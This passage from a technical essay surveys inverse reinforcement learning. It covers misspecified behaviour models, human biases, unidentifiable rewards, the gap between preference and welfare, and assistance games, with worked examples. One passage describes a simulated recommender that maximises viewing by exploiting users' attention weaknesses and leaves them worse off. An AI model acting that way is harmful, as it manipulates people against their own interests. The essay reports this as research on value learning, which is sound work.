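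Allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1, the person takes the reward of 1 with probability 0.622, and an observer who fits a Boltzmann model with the wrong discount factor infers a later reward of 0.62. More data only makes the observer more confident. Suppose the observer initially considers later rewards of 0 and 2 equally likely. After a hundred choices, 62 of them for the reward of 1, the observer will consider 0 about 190,000 times as likely as 2.

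The assumed behaviour model is misspecified when it does not match how the demonstrator acts. Every model of a person is misspecified to some degree, so the practical issue is how large the mismatch can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

### How much error each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mismatches are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Which ones are harmless depends on the assumed model and on what the observer needs the reward for.

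An observer who needs only the best policy can assume Boltzmann rationality even when the demonstrator is not Boltzmann-rational, as long as the optimal actions in each state are the ones the demonstrator takes most often. The other actions can have any smaller probabilities above zero. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policies because the observer treats differences in log-probability as differences in Q-value, so the most common actions always get the highest value.

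Recovering the full ranking of policies is much harder. It requires the demonstrator to be exactly Boltzmann-rational, and only the temperature may differ from the assumed one. For example, suppose an agent in the two rooms presses the button that leads to B 60% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that heading for B is best, but also infers that a wrong press lowers the return by 0.41 in A and 2.20 in B, when the true loss is 0.9 in either room. For an agent that starts in A, always pressing "switch" has a true return of 4.74, and always pressing "stay" has a return of 0. Under the inferred reward, "switch" falls 10.4 short of the best policy and "stay" falls 4.1 short, so the observer wrongly ranks "stay" above "switch".

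The maximum-causal-entropy model also recovers the full ranking only if no assumption other than the temperature is wrong. An observer also cannot safely assume one noisy model when the demonstrator follows the other. For example, if room A has five "switch" buttons, the effect of the earlier spare button grows, and a maximum-causal-entropy agent at temperature 1 leaves B 52% of the time. A Boltzmann observer would conclude that leaving B is the best action.

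The optimal model assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action and no others. If the demonstrator takes any other set of actions, the observer infers a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward.

Only the first of these conditions is one that people might often meet, since someone can make many mistakes and still choose the best action most of the time. Systematic biases can lead people to violate even that one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. One who assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

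### Whether small errors stay small

An observer might accept a slightly wrong reward if the model is only slightly wrong. To find out whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, Skalse and Abate measure the reward error with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They prove that a behaviour model is robust to small changes in behaviour only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward has this property, so neither of the noisy models is robust in this sense.

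The problem arises when the demonstrator's preferences are weak. The opposite rewards compared earlier, 0.01 and −0.01 for being in room B, have a STARC distance of 1, but the agent heads for B with probability 0.502 under the first and 0.498 under the second. Telling these probabilities apart by two standard errors would take about 50,000 button presses, and a slight habit of favouring one button could outweigh the difference. Skalse and Abate accept that such weak rewards are unlikely and suggest setting a minimum size for rewards. If the reward for B is 1, a habit would have to lower the probability of heading for B from 0.711 to below 0.5 to reverse the inferred preference.

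Their results for a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics sound worse. However small the mistake, there is some true reward for which the observer infers a reward about 0.5 away, close to the distance between unrelated rewards. Suppose the demonstrator discounts at 0.89, while the observer uses 0.9 for both inference and planning. By the earlier result on transfer, some pair of rewards produces the same behaviour at 0.89 but disagrees completely at 0.9. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, and that reward can't be close to both true rewards. The argument applies to any model in which shaping and redistribution leave behaviour unchanged, so more realistic models will probably have the same weakness.

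As with transfer, these are worst cases, and they rely on large rewards that almost cancel. In the opening example, if the demonstrator discounted at 0.89 instead of 0.5, the noisy observer would estimate the later reward as 1.96, which is nearly right.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, argue more generally that modest errors in the assumed model usually do little harm. They first show that, for any finite record of continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is as close as they like to the assumed model, yet whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. But this demonstrator has to depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

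Their main result is an upper bound on the average error in the reward parameters θ:

E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(demonstrator ‖ model)].

The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c is a lower limit on how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change, and it must be positive. Roughly, a positive c means that once an action has become less likely as a reward rises, it cannot become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

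In the two rooms, with the weight on B as the only unknown, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the agent's is 0.89 recovers a weight of 0.989 instead of 1. This error is as small as expected from the argument. But the paper also has a separate formula that bounds the divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor, and this bound is very loose. Here it is 3.6, while the actual divergence is about 0.00001.

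The condition on c also excludes the cases that concern Skalse and Abate. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, their log-probabilities are the same, so c cannot be positive. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they set this ambiguity aside. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters, and say it is unclear how often the curvature condition holds. The two sets of results are compatible because a small error in the model has little effect on quantities that the behaviour determines firmly, but can have a large effect on those it barely constrains.

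### Biases that help and biases that hurt

A demonstrator's bias can make behaviour less informative, or it can mislead an observer who doesn't know about it. To separate these effects, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased demonstrators by altering parts of the Bellman equation. Some demonstrators misjudged the transition probabilities, some planned only a few steps ahead, and others felt losses more strongly than gains. The tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each, a small grid with holes to avoid, and a driving simulation.

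The demonstrator's bias often helped the observer when the observer knew what it was. In the random environments, with 30 recorded steps, every type of bias except the distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational demonstrator. Optimism, in which the demonstrator overestimates the chance of good outcomes, was the most informative.

The driving simulation shows why. It had four possible rewards, so identifying the right one would give an observer log 4, or 1.39 nats, of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards, and the observer gained only 0.004 nats. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove worse, but its behaviour varied with the reward, because it left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. The observer gained 0.696 nats from this driver, about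 as much as from ruling out half the candidates.

An observer that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that kept its prior. In the grid, a short-sighted agent headed for a small reward nearby because a larger one was beyond its horizon. An observer assuming Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the distant reward was not much larger.

An approximate model was often enough. When the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, its inferences were in many cases much better than under the Boltzmann assumption. They were also better when it mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. Finding the right kind of bias therefore seems to matter more than measuring it precisely.

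### Options and information missing from the model

Even a perfectly rational person can mislead an observer who is wrong about the available options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

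Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one random set, while the observer assumed the person had chosen from a different set. They divided the mismatches into five classes and ran 24 cases of each. The median loss was zero in every class, so the mistake usually didn't change which policy looked best. The average loss was below 0.25 in four classes and 2.06 in the fifth, and one case reached 24.7.

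In that fifth class, the observer's list included the best path, which the person could not take, and left out some paths that the person could take. The person's choice could then be the worst path on the observer's list. In one case, the person chose the better of two poor paths, and the observer inferred that they liked lava and long paths.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. A longer list is likely to include some options worse than the chosen one, which makes a complete reversal less likely. But this wouldn't have helped in the peanut example, where the observer mistakenly included a packet the shopper never noticed. An observer should probably ask people which options they considered, if it can.

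The record may also omit information that the demonstrator had. Suppose two patients have identical charts, but a doctor withholds a drug from one because a relative mentioned an allergy. The doctor's choices then look inconsistent and, in a model that assumes noisy choices, they look like a weak preference. Rust's private shocks don't cover this case, because an allergy persists from one step to the next. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) develops a method to estimate how much information might be missing in this way, and tests it on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive-care records.

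### Three kinds of remedy

The most direct remedy is a richer behaviour model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers preferences while allowing for false beliefs and an approximation of hyperbolic discounting. Shah and colleagues based some of their simulated demonstrators on this work. In their grids, the naive hyperbolic discounter stops at a small reward on the way to a large one, while the sophisticated discounter takes a longer, more dangerous route around it. An observer with a standard model could conclude that the naive agent prefers the small reward and that the sophisticated agent dislikes it.

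A richer model has to include the right bias, and each new bias gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. Even the correct model may not be enough because, as described earlier, knowing that someone discounts hyperbolically doesn't generally reveal what a more patient version of them should do.

The second remedy is to learn the bias from tasks with known rewards. In the opening example, the observer could offer the same person a choice between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 after one step. At temperature 1, the person would take the immediate reward with probability 0.562, from which the observer could infer a discount factor of 0.5. The observer could then use this factor to recover the correct later reward of 2 from the first choice. This works only if the person discounts the same way in both tasks.

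Shah and colleagues tested this idea with a neural network that learns how the demonstrator plans. They used 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares and 8,000 demonstrations, each in a different task. In one version, the network was trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards of the other 1,000. In another, no rewards were known, and the network began as an approximately optimal planner and then adapted to the demonstrator. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner earned with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column replaces the network with an exact planner that allows for neither bias nor noise.

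| Demonstrator | Network, assumed optimal | Network, assumed Boltzmann | Network, bias learned from known rewards | Network, bias learned without known rewards | Exact planner, assumed optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
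| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias gave the best results on average. But for demonstrators without noise, the exact planner did better even though it ignored their biases, because the network planned imprecisely. Those demonstrators usually reached the most valuable square despite their biases, and locating that square is enough for a planner to get most of the reward. Ignoring noise hurt performance far more than ignoring any of the biases.

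Starting from the assumption of near-optimality was essential when no rewards were known. Without it, the inferred rewards yielded only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet the version without it was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do when the walls moved, correctly predicting 72.4% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimality. A learned behaviour model can therefore predict behaviour well in new conditions even when the reward inferred with it is almost useless.

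All these learned models also assume that the demonstrator plans the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most work on human biases treats the person's policy as fixed. Under that assumption, a beginner's early mistakes would count as evidence about what they want. The paper instead studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning.

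The third remedy is to assume less about the mistakes. The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues needs only a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. At a discount factor of 0.9, someone who always takes the reward of 1 in the opening example falls 0.62 short. If the observer allows a shortfall of that size, the later reward can be anything up to 2, which includes the true value. The observer still has to choose the limit, with the risks described earlier. Other methods protect against one particular error, such as an algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021), cited by Skalse and Abate, that is designed to tolerate wrong transition dynamics.

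### Evidence from people

Tests with people are rarer, partly because nobody knows their true rewards. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ten people a task with a known goal, landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's position using behaviour models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitated policy itself. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model came closer to the imitated policy, and no small mismatch caused a large error.

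This supports the view that modest errors are harmless, but the conditions were favourable. Only the pad's position was unknown, which left little room for ambiguity. The observer's model also improved by mixing in the policy that generated the data, whereas a real observer might improve one part of its model and leave another badly wrong.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. It compared standard AIRL, which assumes that people plan over the whole task, with a version that explicitly weights rewards over only a limited number of steps. That number varies with the situation, and a learned estimate replaces everything beyond it.

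The new version raised accuracy in predicting held-out actions from 54.9% to 64.7% on the crossing task and from 62.9% to 71.8% on the motorway. Behavioural cloning was still more accurate, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. On the crossing task, the correlation between the two methods' rewards was about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between repeated runs of the same method. On the motorway, it was about 0.86, compared with 0.83 to 0.88. Replacing the behaviour model therefore changed the reward only slightly more than retraining did on the crossing task, and no more than retraining did on the motorway.

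This is the best recent evidence that a better model of human planning may not greatly change the inferred reward. It doesn't show that either reward is right, because both methods learn from the same data in much the same way and could share errors. Two rewards with a correlation of this size can also differ in important ways, as they did in the two rooms. A stronger test would use both rewards to predict how the same people behave after a change to the traffic or the scoring.

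On the motorway, how much a person's inferred planning depth shifted near another car was related to their self-reported impulsivity, but the measure agreed only weakly between training runs, with values of 0.17 to 0.28. When an observer adds a psychological parameter to improve predictions, the fitted value may not describe the person.

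## From a recovered reward to what a person prefers

A reward function can explain a person's choices without describing what she values. Suppose a woman takes the slow bus to work every morning, and an observer finds a reward function that reproduces all her trips by assigning a small positive reward to each minute on the bus. She may not like the bus. She may ride it only because it gets her to work, because she wrongly believes that the train takes longer, or because she has lost her driving licence. She may have stopped thinking about the journey years ago and ride out of habit. Or she may ride to keep an anxious neighbour company, though she would be happier on the train. Each of these possibilities undermines a different step in the inference from the recovered reward to her values.

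The observer wants to know a person's intrinsic preferences, meaning what she values for its own sake. But a reward that predicts her choices may instead reflect what she values as a means to something else, or what she does out of habit, error or constraint.

### Means and ends

Because of potential shaping, a fitted reward can assign to the bus part of the value of arriving at work. An observer can often detect this by changing which means lead to the goal. If the office moves next to a railway station and the woman starts taking the train, the bus was probably a means. Swapping the buttons in the two rooms tests for the same thing.

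Such changes can't always separate means from ends, because shaping defined on transitions leaves choices the same under any dynamics. Take the earlier shaped reward that pays 0.9 for each transition into B, and suppose the agent switches from A to B and the episode then ends unexpectedly. The agent has gained 0.9 under the shaped reward but nothing under the true reward. An observer who only predicts choices can ignore this difference, but one who wants to know how much a person got out of a plan that was cut short needs to see choices made before a known deadline or ask the person directly.

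### Mistaken beliefs

Behaviour depends on what people want and on what they think will happen. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns to show why this makes preferences hard to infer. In the two-room example, the agent's behaviour consists of two probabilities, one for each room. From these, an observer who assumes nothing must infer nine numbers: four rewards, four beliefs about where the buttons lead, and a discount factor.

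Suppose the buttons swap effects and the agent does not notice. It keeps pressing the same buttons, which now take it to A with probability 0.711. An observer who knows about the swap, and assumes that the agent does too, will conclude that a step in A is worth 1 more than a step in B, when in fact a step in B is worth 1 more.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, the study mentioned earlier, and inferred beliefs from a known reward. Professional players aim each serve at the receiver's left, right or body. The server's reward was 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. From match records, they estimated how often each kind of serve landed in and how often the server then won the point. They then estimated these chances again, this time requiring the players' choices of direction to make sense given the chances, and treated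 these second estimates as the players' beliefs.

Andy Murray won about 72% of his service games against Novak Djokovic. If Djokovic's returns had stayed the same, the best choice of serve directions would have won Murray 87%. Planning only to the end of each point, but with correct beliefs, would have won him 86%, so short-sightedness made little difference. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem was mistaken beliefs about which serves worked. An observer who assumed the players' beliefs were correct would have had to invent another motive to explain their serves, such as a preference for serving to the left.

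Even with a known reward, the inferred beliefs depend on the behaviour model. If Murray plans for the whole service game, the beliefs that best fit his serves imply that he expects to win only 58% of these games. If he plans only for the current point, they imply 72%, which is right overall, but the beliefs about particular serves are still wrong. The study also leaves out private information that lasts through a match, such as an injury. A real opponent would also adapt to a new pattern of serving.

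Outside sport, people seldom agree on the reward in advance. It is often easier to correct a person's belief and see whether their choice changes. If the woman switches to the train after learning how long it takes, her old choice was weak evidence of how much she likes buses. If she keeps taking the bus, she may like it, or she may be acting from habit.

### Forbidden options

People also avoid some options because a rule forbids them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the shortest route earns 10 and passes through a certain place, while the next-shortest earns 9 and avoids it. An expert always takes the second route, which could mean that the place is off limits or that the expert dislikes it enough to give up as much as 1.5 in reward to avoid it. If the second route's reward falls to 8, an expert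 who dislikes the place will go through it, since 10 − 1.5 is more than 8, but an expert who obeys a prohibition will not.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such prohibitions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. It forbids high-reward routes that the demonstrator never took, while keeping the list of prohibitions short. Researchers usually assume that they know the reward, because many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both.

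That assumption doesn't help an observer find the reward, but offering the expert a larger payment to take the shortest route can. If the expert then takes that route, the obstacle was a dislike. If no payment is enough, a prohibition becomes more plausible, although a very strong dislike would look the same.

A recovered constraint can also mix up what a person wants to avoid with the physical limits of the system they control. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint-learning methods tend to recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure itself. A careful driver avoids both, so examples of safe driving don't distinguish them. Suppose a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared but cannot swerve. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so the method will forbid driving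 at that speed within 40 metres of a wall. The driver only wants to avoid hitting the wall, and the 40 metres depends on the brakes. On ice, where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop, so a car that obeys the learned rule can still crash.

### One behaviour, many planners

Everything so far has assumed that the person is reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

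1. A person's policy π results from a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. In symbols, π = p(R).
2. At best, the observer learns π perfectly, including what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. For any reward whatever, some planner produces π. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
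4. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair that fits.
5. The pair that most people would consider reasonable is more complex than these absurd ones.
6. The observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

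Take the optimal agent in the two rooms, which always heads for B. At least three accounts fit it perfectly.

| Account | Reward for each step in B | How the agent chooses | What would help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks B | 1 | Takes the action with the highest return | Keeping it in B |
| It avoids what it values | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest return | Keeping it in A |
| It acts from habit | 0 | Presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B, whatever the reward | Nothing |

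If the agent were acting from a simple habit, swapping the buttons would reveal it, because the agent would keep pressing the old ones. But if the agent switched buttons, the observer could still attribute its behaviour to a larger habit, with one rule for the old wiring and another for the new. The agent that avoids what it values is even harder to exclude. Choosing the lowest return under a reward of −1 is the same as choosing the highest under a reward of 1, so this agent behaves like the seeker in every environment. More experiments therefore cannot distinguish the two, although they can resolve much of the ambiguity described in earlier sections.

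### Does simplicity favour the right account?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer programme that produces a description of something. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a programme for any pair that fits into a programme for π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. The habit account is close to that limit because it consists of π, a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward. The account on which the agent avoids what it values is only two minus signs longer than the one on which it seeks what it values.

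Complexity depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to give the correct pair the shortest programme of all. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and restrict their claim to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programmes. That restriction seems fair, since an observer who could design a language that favours the correct pair would already know the answer.

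Another objection concerns the word "about" in the fourth premise. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so an account ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. The proofs allow differences of this size, so they show only that simplicity gives the right account no large, reliable advantage, not that all the accounts are equally probable. But there is little reason to expect the small differences in length to favour the right account, because an instruction to choose the lowest number is no longer than one to choose the highest.

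Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much either. If running time counts as well as length, the habit account still ranks near the top, because following a habit is quick. Requiring a simple reward also favours the habit account, because its reward is zero, which is as simple as a reward can be.

A stronger reply is that the simplest description of π may itself contain something like goals. A chess engine's moves have a short description only because the engine scores positions and searches ahead, so any short programme for its moves will probably contain a score and a search, even if we call the programme a habit. The same may be true of people, but an observer would still have to decide which parts of the programme were goals and which were errors.

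The fifth premise has the least support, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable account must contain a great deal of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this difference and its cause. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. This makes it plausible that the reasonable account contains information that π lacks. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this premise, because even if the reasonable account is about as simple as the absurd ones, we still can't identify it by its simplicity.

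### Assumptions and evidence from outside behaviour

People infer what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of these assumptions. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They doubt that anyone could write out a complete list of such assumptions by hand.

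A few assumptions may still rule out a lot. Assuming that people seldom choose the worst available option rules out the agent that avoids what it values, and few would object to that assumption. Shah and colleagues used a similar one when they started their network from near-optimal planning, without which it did badly. More plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. The noisy agent's presses towards A could be slips or responses to reasons the observer cannot see, and we cannot tell which just by assuming that people are fairly sensible.

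Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help show what they prefer. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win the money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and be judging from his confidence that he will. Either motive could explain the call, but an observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she expected to win or lose.

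Response times, eye movements and brain recordings might play this role for people, but they all need interpretation. Reading Alice's calculation requires knowing that a certain quantity represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain are not labelled. Such evidence therefore reduces the need for normative assumptions but does not remove it.

### When choice and good come apart

What someone prefers may not be what is good for them, even if we have identified it correctly. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when another person's suffering upsets you and helping them also makes you feel better. If you help because you think the suffering is wrong, although it does not make you worse off, you act from commitment, and your choice may go against your own welfare. The woman who takes the bus for her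 neighbour's sake could be acting from either motive.

Sen later described a dinner guest who declines the last apple out of politeness but would have taken one if there had been two. An observer whose model omits manners will find the guest's taste for apples inconsistent. Adding a feature for "last apple" corrects the prediction, but the reward then combines politeness with the pleasure of eating, so a helper who treats the total as the guest's enjoyment will misjudge how much the guest enjoys apples.

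A defender of inferring welfare from choice could answer that people judge their own good better than outsiders do. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep much of this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). On their criterion, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, however the choice is presented. They also allow an observer to discard choices made in error. In earlier work they described American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, though their choice to step out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

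This criterion is cautious, but it often gives no answer. The gym member from the earlier example chooses the full plan at first but prefers to go home once at the gym, so neither option is unambiguously better. The observer must then decide which of the two preferences to disregard, which requires the same kind of normative assumption as before.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman instead treats a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including duties and other people's interests. Choices result from preferences, beliefs and constraints. Romeo chooses death because he believes that Juliet is dead, so we cannot infer that he prefers death to a life with her. Preferences are good evidence of welfare only when people are pursuing their own good, know the relevant facts and judge well. On this account, IRL could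 recover a person's preferences perfectly without finding either their welfare or their intrinsic preferences, because the ranking already combines means, ends and obligations.

A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong shows how far choice and good can diverge. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, and another five concern tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches to the end is

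exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only Δ_R affects how much the user benefits. A system that knew everything about the users and maximised viewing got them to finish 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average benefit of about −2.4. A system that chose the videos they would most enjoy had only 46% of them watched to the end, and an average benefit of about 3.

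Gorman and Armstrong built the gap into the model, so these figures do not measure real recommenders. The formula treats the two distances identically, so no viewing record, however long, could show which five features the users enjoy, and someone has to supply that information.

### Preferences that no reward expresses

The inference also assumes that some reward function could express what the person wants. Suppose the agent in the two rooms may start in either room and wants to press the same button every time, but does not care which. "Always stay" and "always switch" should then be equally good, and better than any other policy. If both policies are optimal, both buttons must be optimal in each room. But then every combination of buttons is optimal too, including the inconsistent ones, so no reward of the form r(s, a) can express what the agent wants.

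Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether we describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

Adding memory to the state usually fixes the problem. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for repeating it is enough. However, each added piece of history multiplies the number of states. If the state included the entire past, the observer would see each state only once and could learn nothing general from it.

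*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives exact conditions for a reward to exist. The person's preferences over gambles between possible histories must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility. They must be complete, so that any two gambles can be compared, as well as transitive and continuous, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change their order. A further condition concerns time. Putting the same first step in front of two futures must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor, which may depend on that step but not on the futures. In symbols, if u is the value of a history and t the first step,

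u(t, F) − u(t, G) = γ(t) [u(F) − u(G)]

for all futures F and G. The agent that wants consistency violates this. After "stay", a future of staying is better than a future of switching, and after "switch" it is worse.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem and Abel and colleagues' counterexamples are therefore compatible. The theorem gives conditions for an observer to check, and a preference for variety, fairness or keeping promises may well fail them unless the state records the relevant past.

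Completeness is also doubtful. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people often have values they cannot measure on one scale. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may still be torn after the law firm offers another £500 a year. If the two careers had been equal in value, the extra money would have made law the better choice. If forced to choose, the person will pick one, and an IRL algorithm will still assign each career a number.

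A set of reward functions can better represent a person who has not reconciled their values. Under this representation, the person prefers one option to another only when every reward in the set agrees. More data should not change this set, whereas it can shrink the feasible reward set, which describes the observer's ignorance. An observer who confuses the two may keep asking questions until the person makes up an answer.

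Preferences also change. Methods such as Ashwood and colleagues' can track a changing reward, but they don't determine whether a helper should serve the earlier reward or the later one. The choice is especially awkward if the helper caused the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected could negotiate. This avoids the need to find one true reward for each person, though people's preferences would presumably still influence what they agree to.

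### Combining choices, comparisons and statements

Since behaviour leaves so much open, an observer should use other evidence too. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat every kind of feedback as a choice from some set of options. A demonstration is a choice among trajectories, an answer to a comparison is a choice between two of them, and switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. If each option c stands for one or more trajectories τ, the person chooses it with probability

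P(c | r) ∝ exp(β E[r(τ) | c]),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The observer can then multiply the probabilities of all the feedback to find which rewards fit best.

Asking an agent to compare options can separate means from ends. Suppose we ask the agent in the two rooms to choose between one step of staying in B and one step of switching from A to B, with the episode ending after that step. Under the true reward, staying is worth 1 more, so at β = 1 the agent chooses it with probability 0.731. Under the look-alike reward, the two options are worth the same, so the probability is 0.5. About twenty answers would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart, which no number of button presses in the original rooms could do.

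An observer can also learn about a person's beliefs and constraints by asking questions, provided that its model includes them. The woman on the bus can say how long she thinks the train takes and whether she is allowed to drive. If the model leaves beliefs out, her answers may make the observer more confident in the wrong reward. Someone who wrongly thinks the train is slow will take the bus and say she prefers it. Ten pieces of feedback that each favour one reward by three to one give combined odds of 59,049 to one if their errors are independent, but the odds should stay at three to one if they all come from the same false belief.

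The formula is also subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. An agent that avoids what it values, and answers questions the same way, will always choose the answer that its reward ranks lower, so its answers will match the seeker's. The formula excludes this possibility only because it assumes that β is positive, meaning that people are more likely to pick what they value more. This assumption is normative, though very mild. It does not establish that people know what is good for them, so comparisons do little to close the gap between preference and welfare unless the observer asks about welfare directly.

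### Helpers that remain uncertain

The other main proposal changes what the machine does with its inferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence about the reward and chooses its actions under the remaining uncertainty. It can therefore gain by asking, waiting or letting the person overrule it.

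The helper in the noisy two-room example shows how this works. As calculated earlier, taking over yields 9, while leaving the agent alone yields 6.40 if its presses towards A are slips and 12.41 if they are responses to unseen reasons. Let q be the probability that they are slips. The helper should take over only if

9 > 6.40q + 12.41(1 − q),

which requires q to be above 0.57. At q = 0.5, leaving the agent alone is worth 9.4 on average. Finding out first is worth 10.7, because the helper would then take over only in the right case. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.3 for a reliable answer. A helper that had settled on slips as its one behaviour model would have taken over at once.

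The calculation depends on q, and watching more presses cannot change q because both accounts predict the same presses. The machine must get q from its designers or from other evidence, such as the agent's own explanation. Even in the assistance game, then, behaviour alone does not determine what the agent prefers, but this is less dangerous because a machine that accounts for its uncertainty has a reason to be careful.

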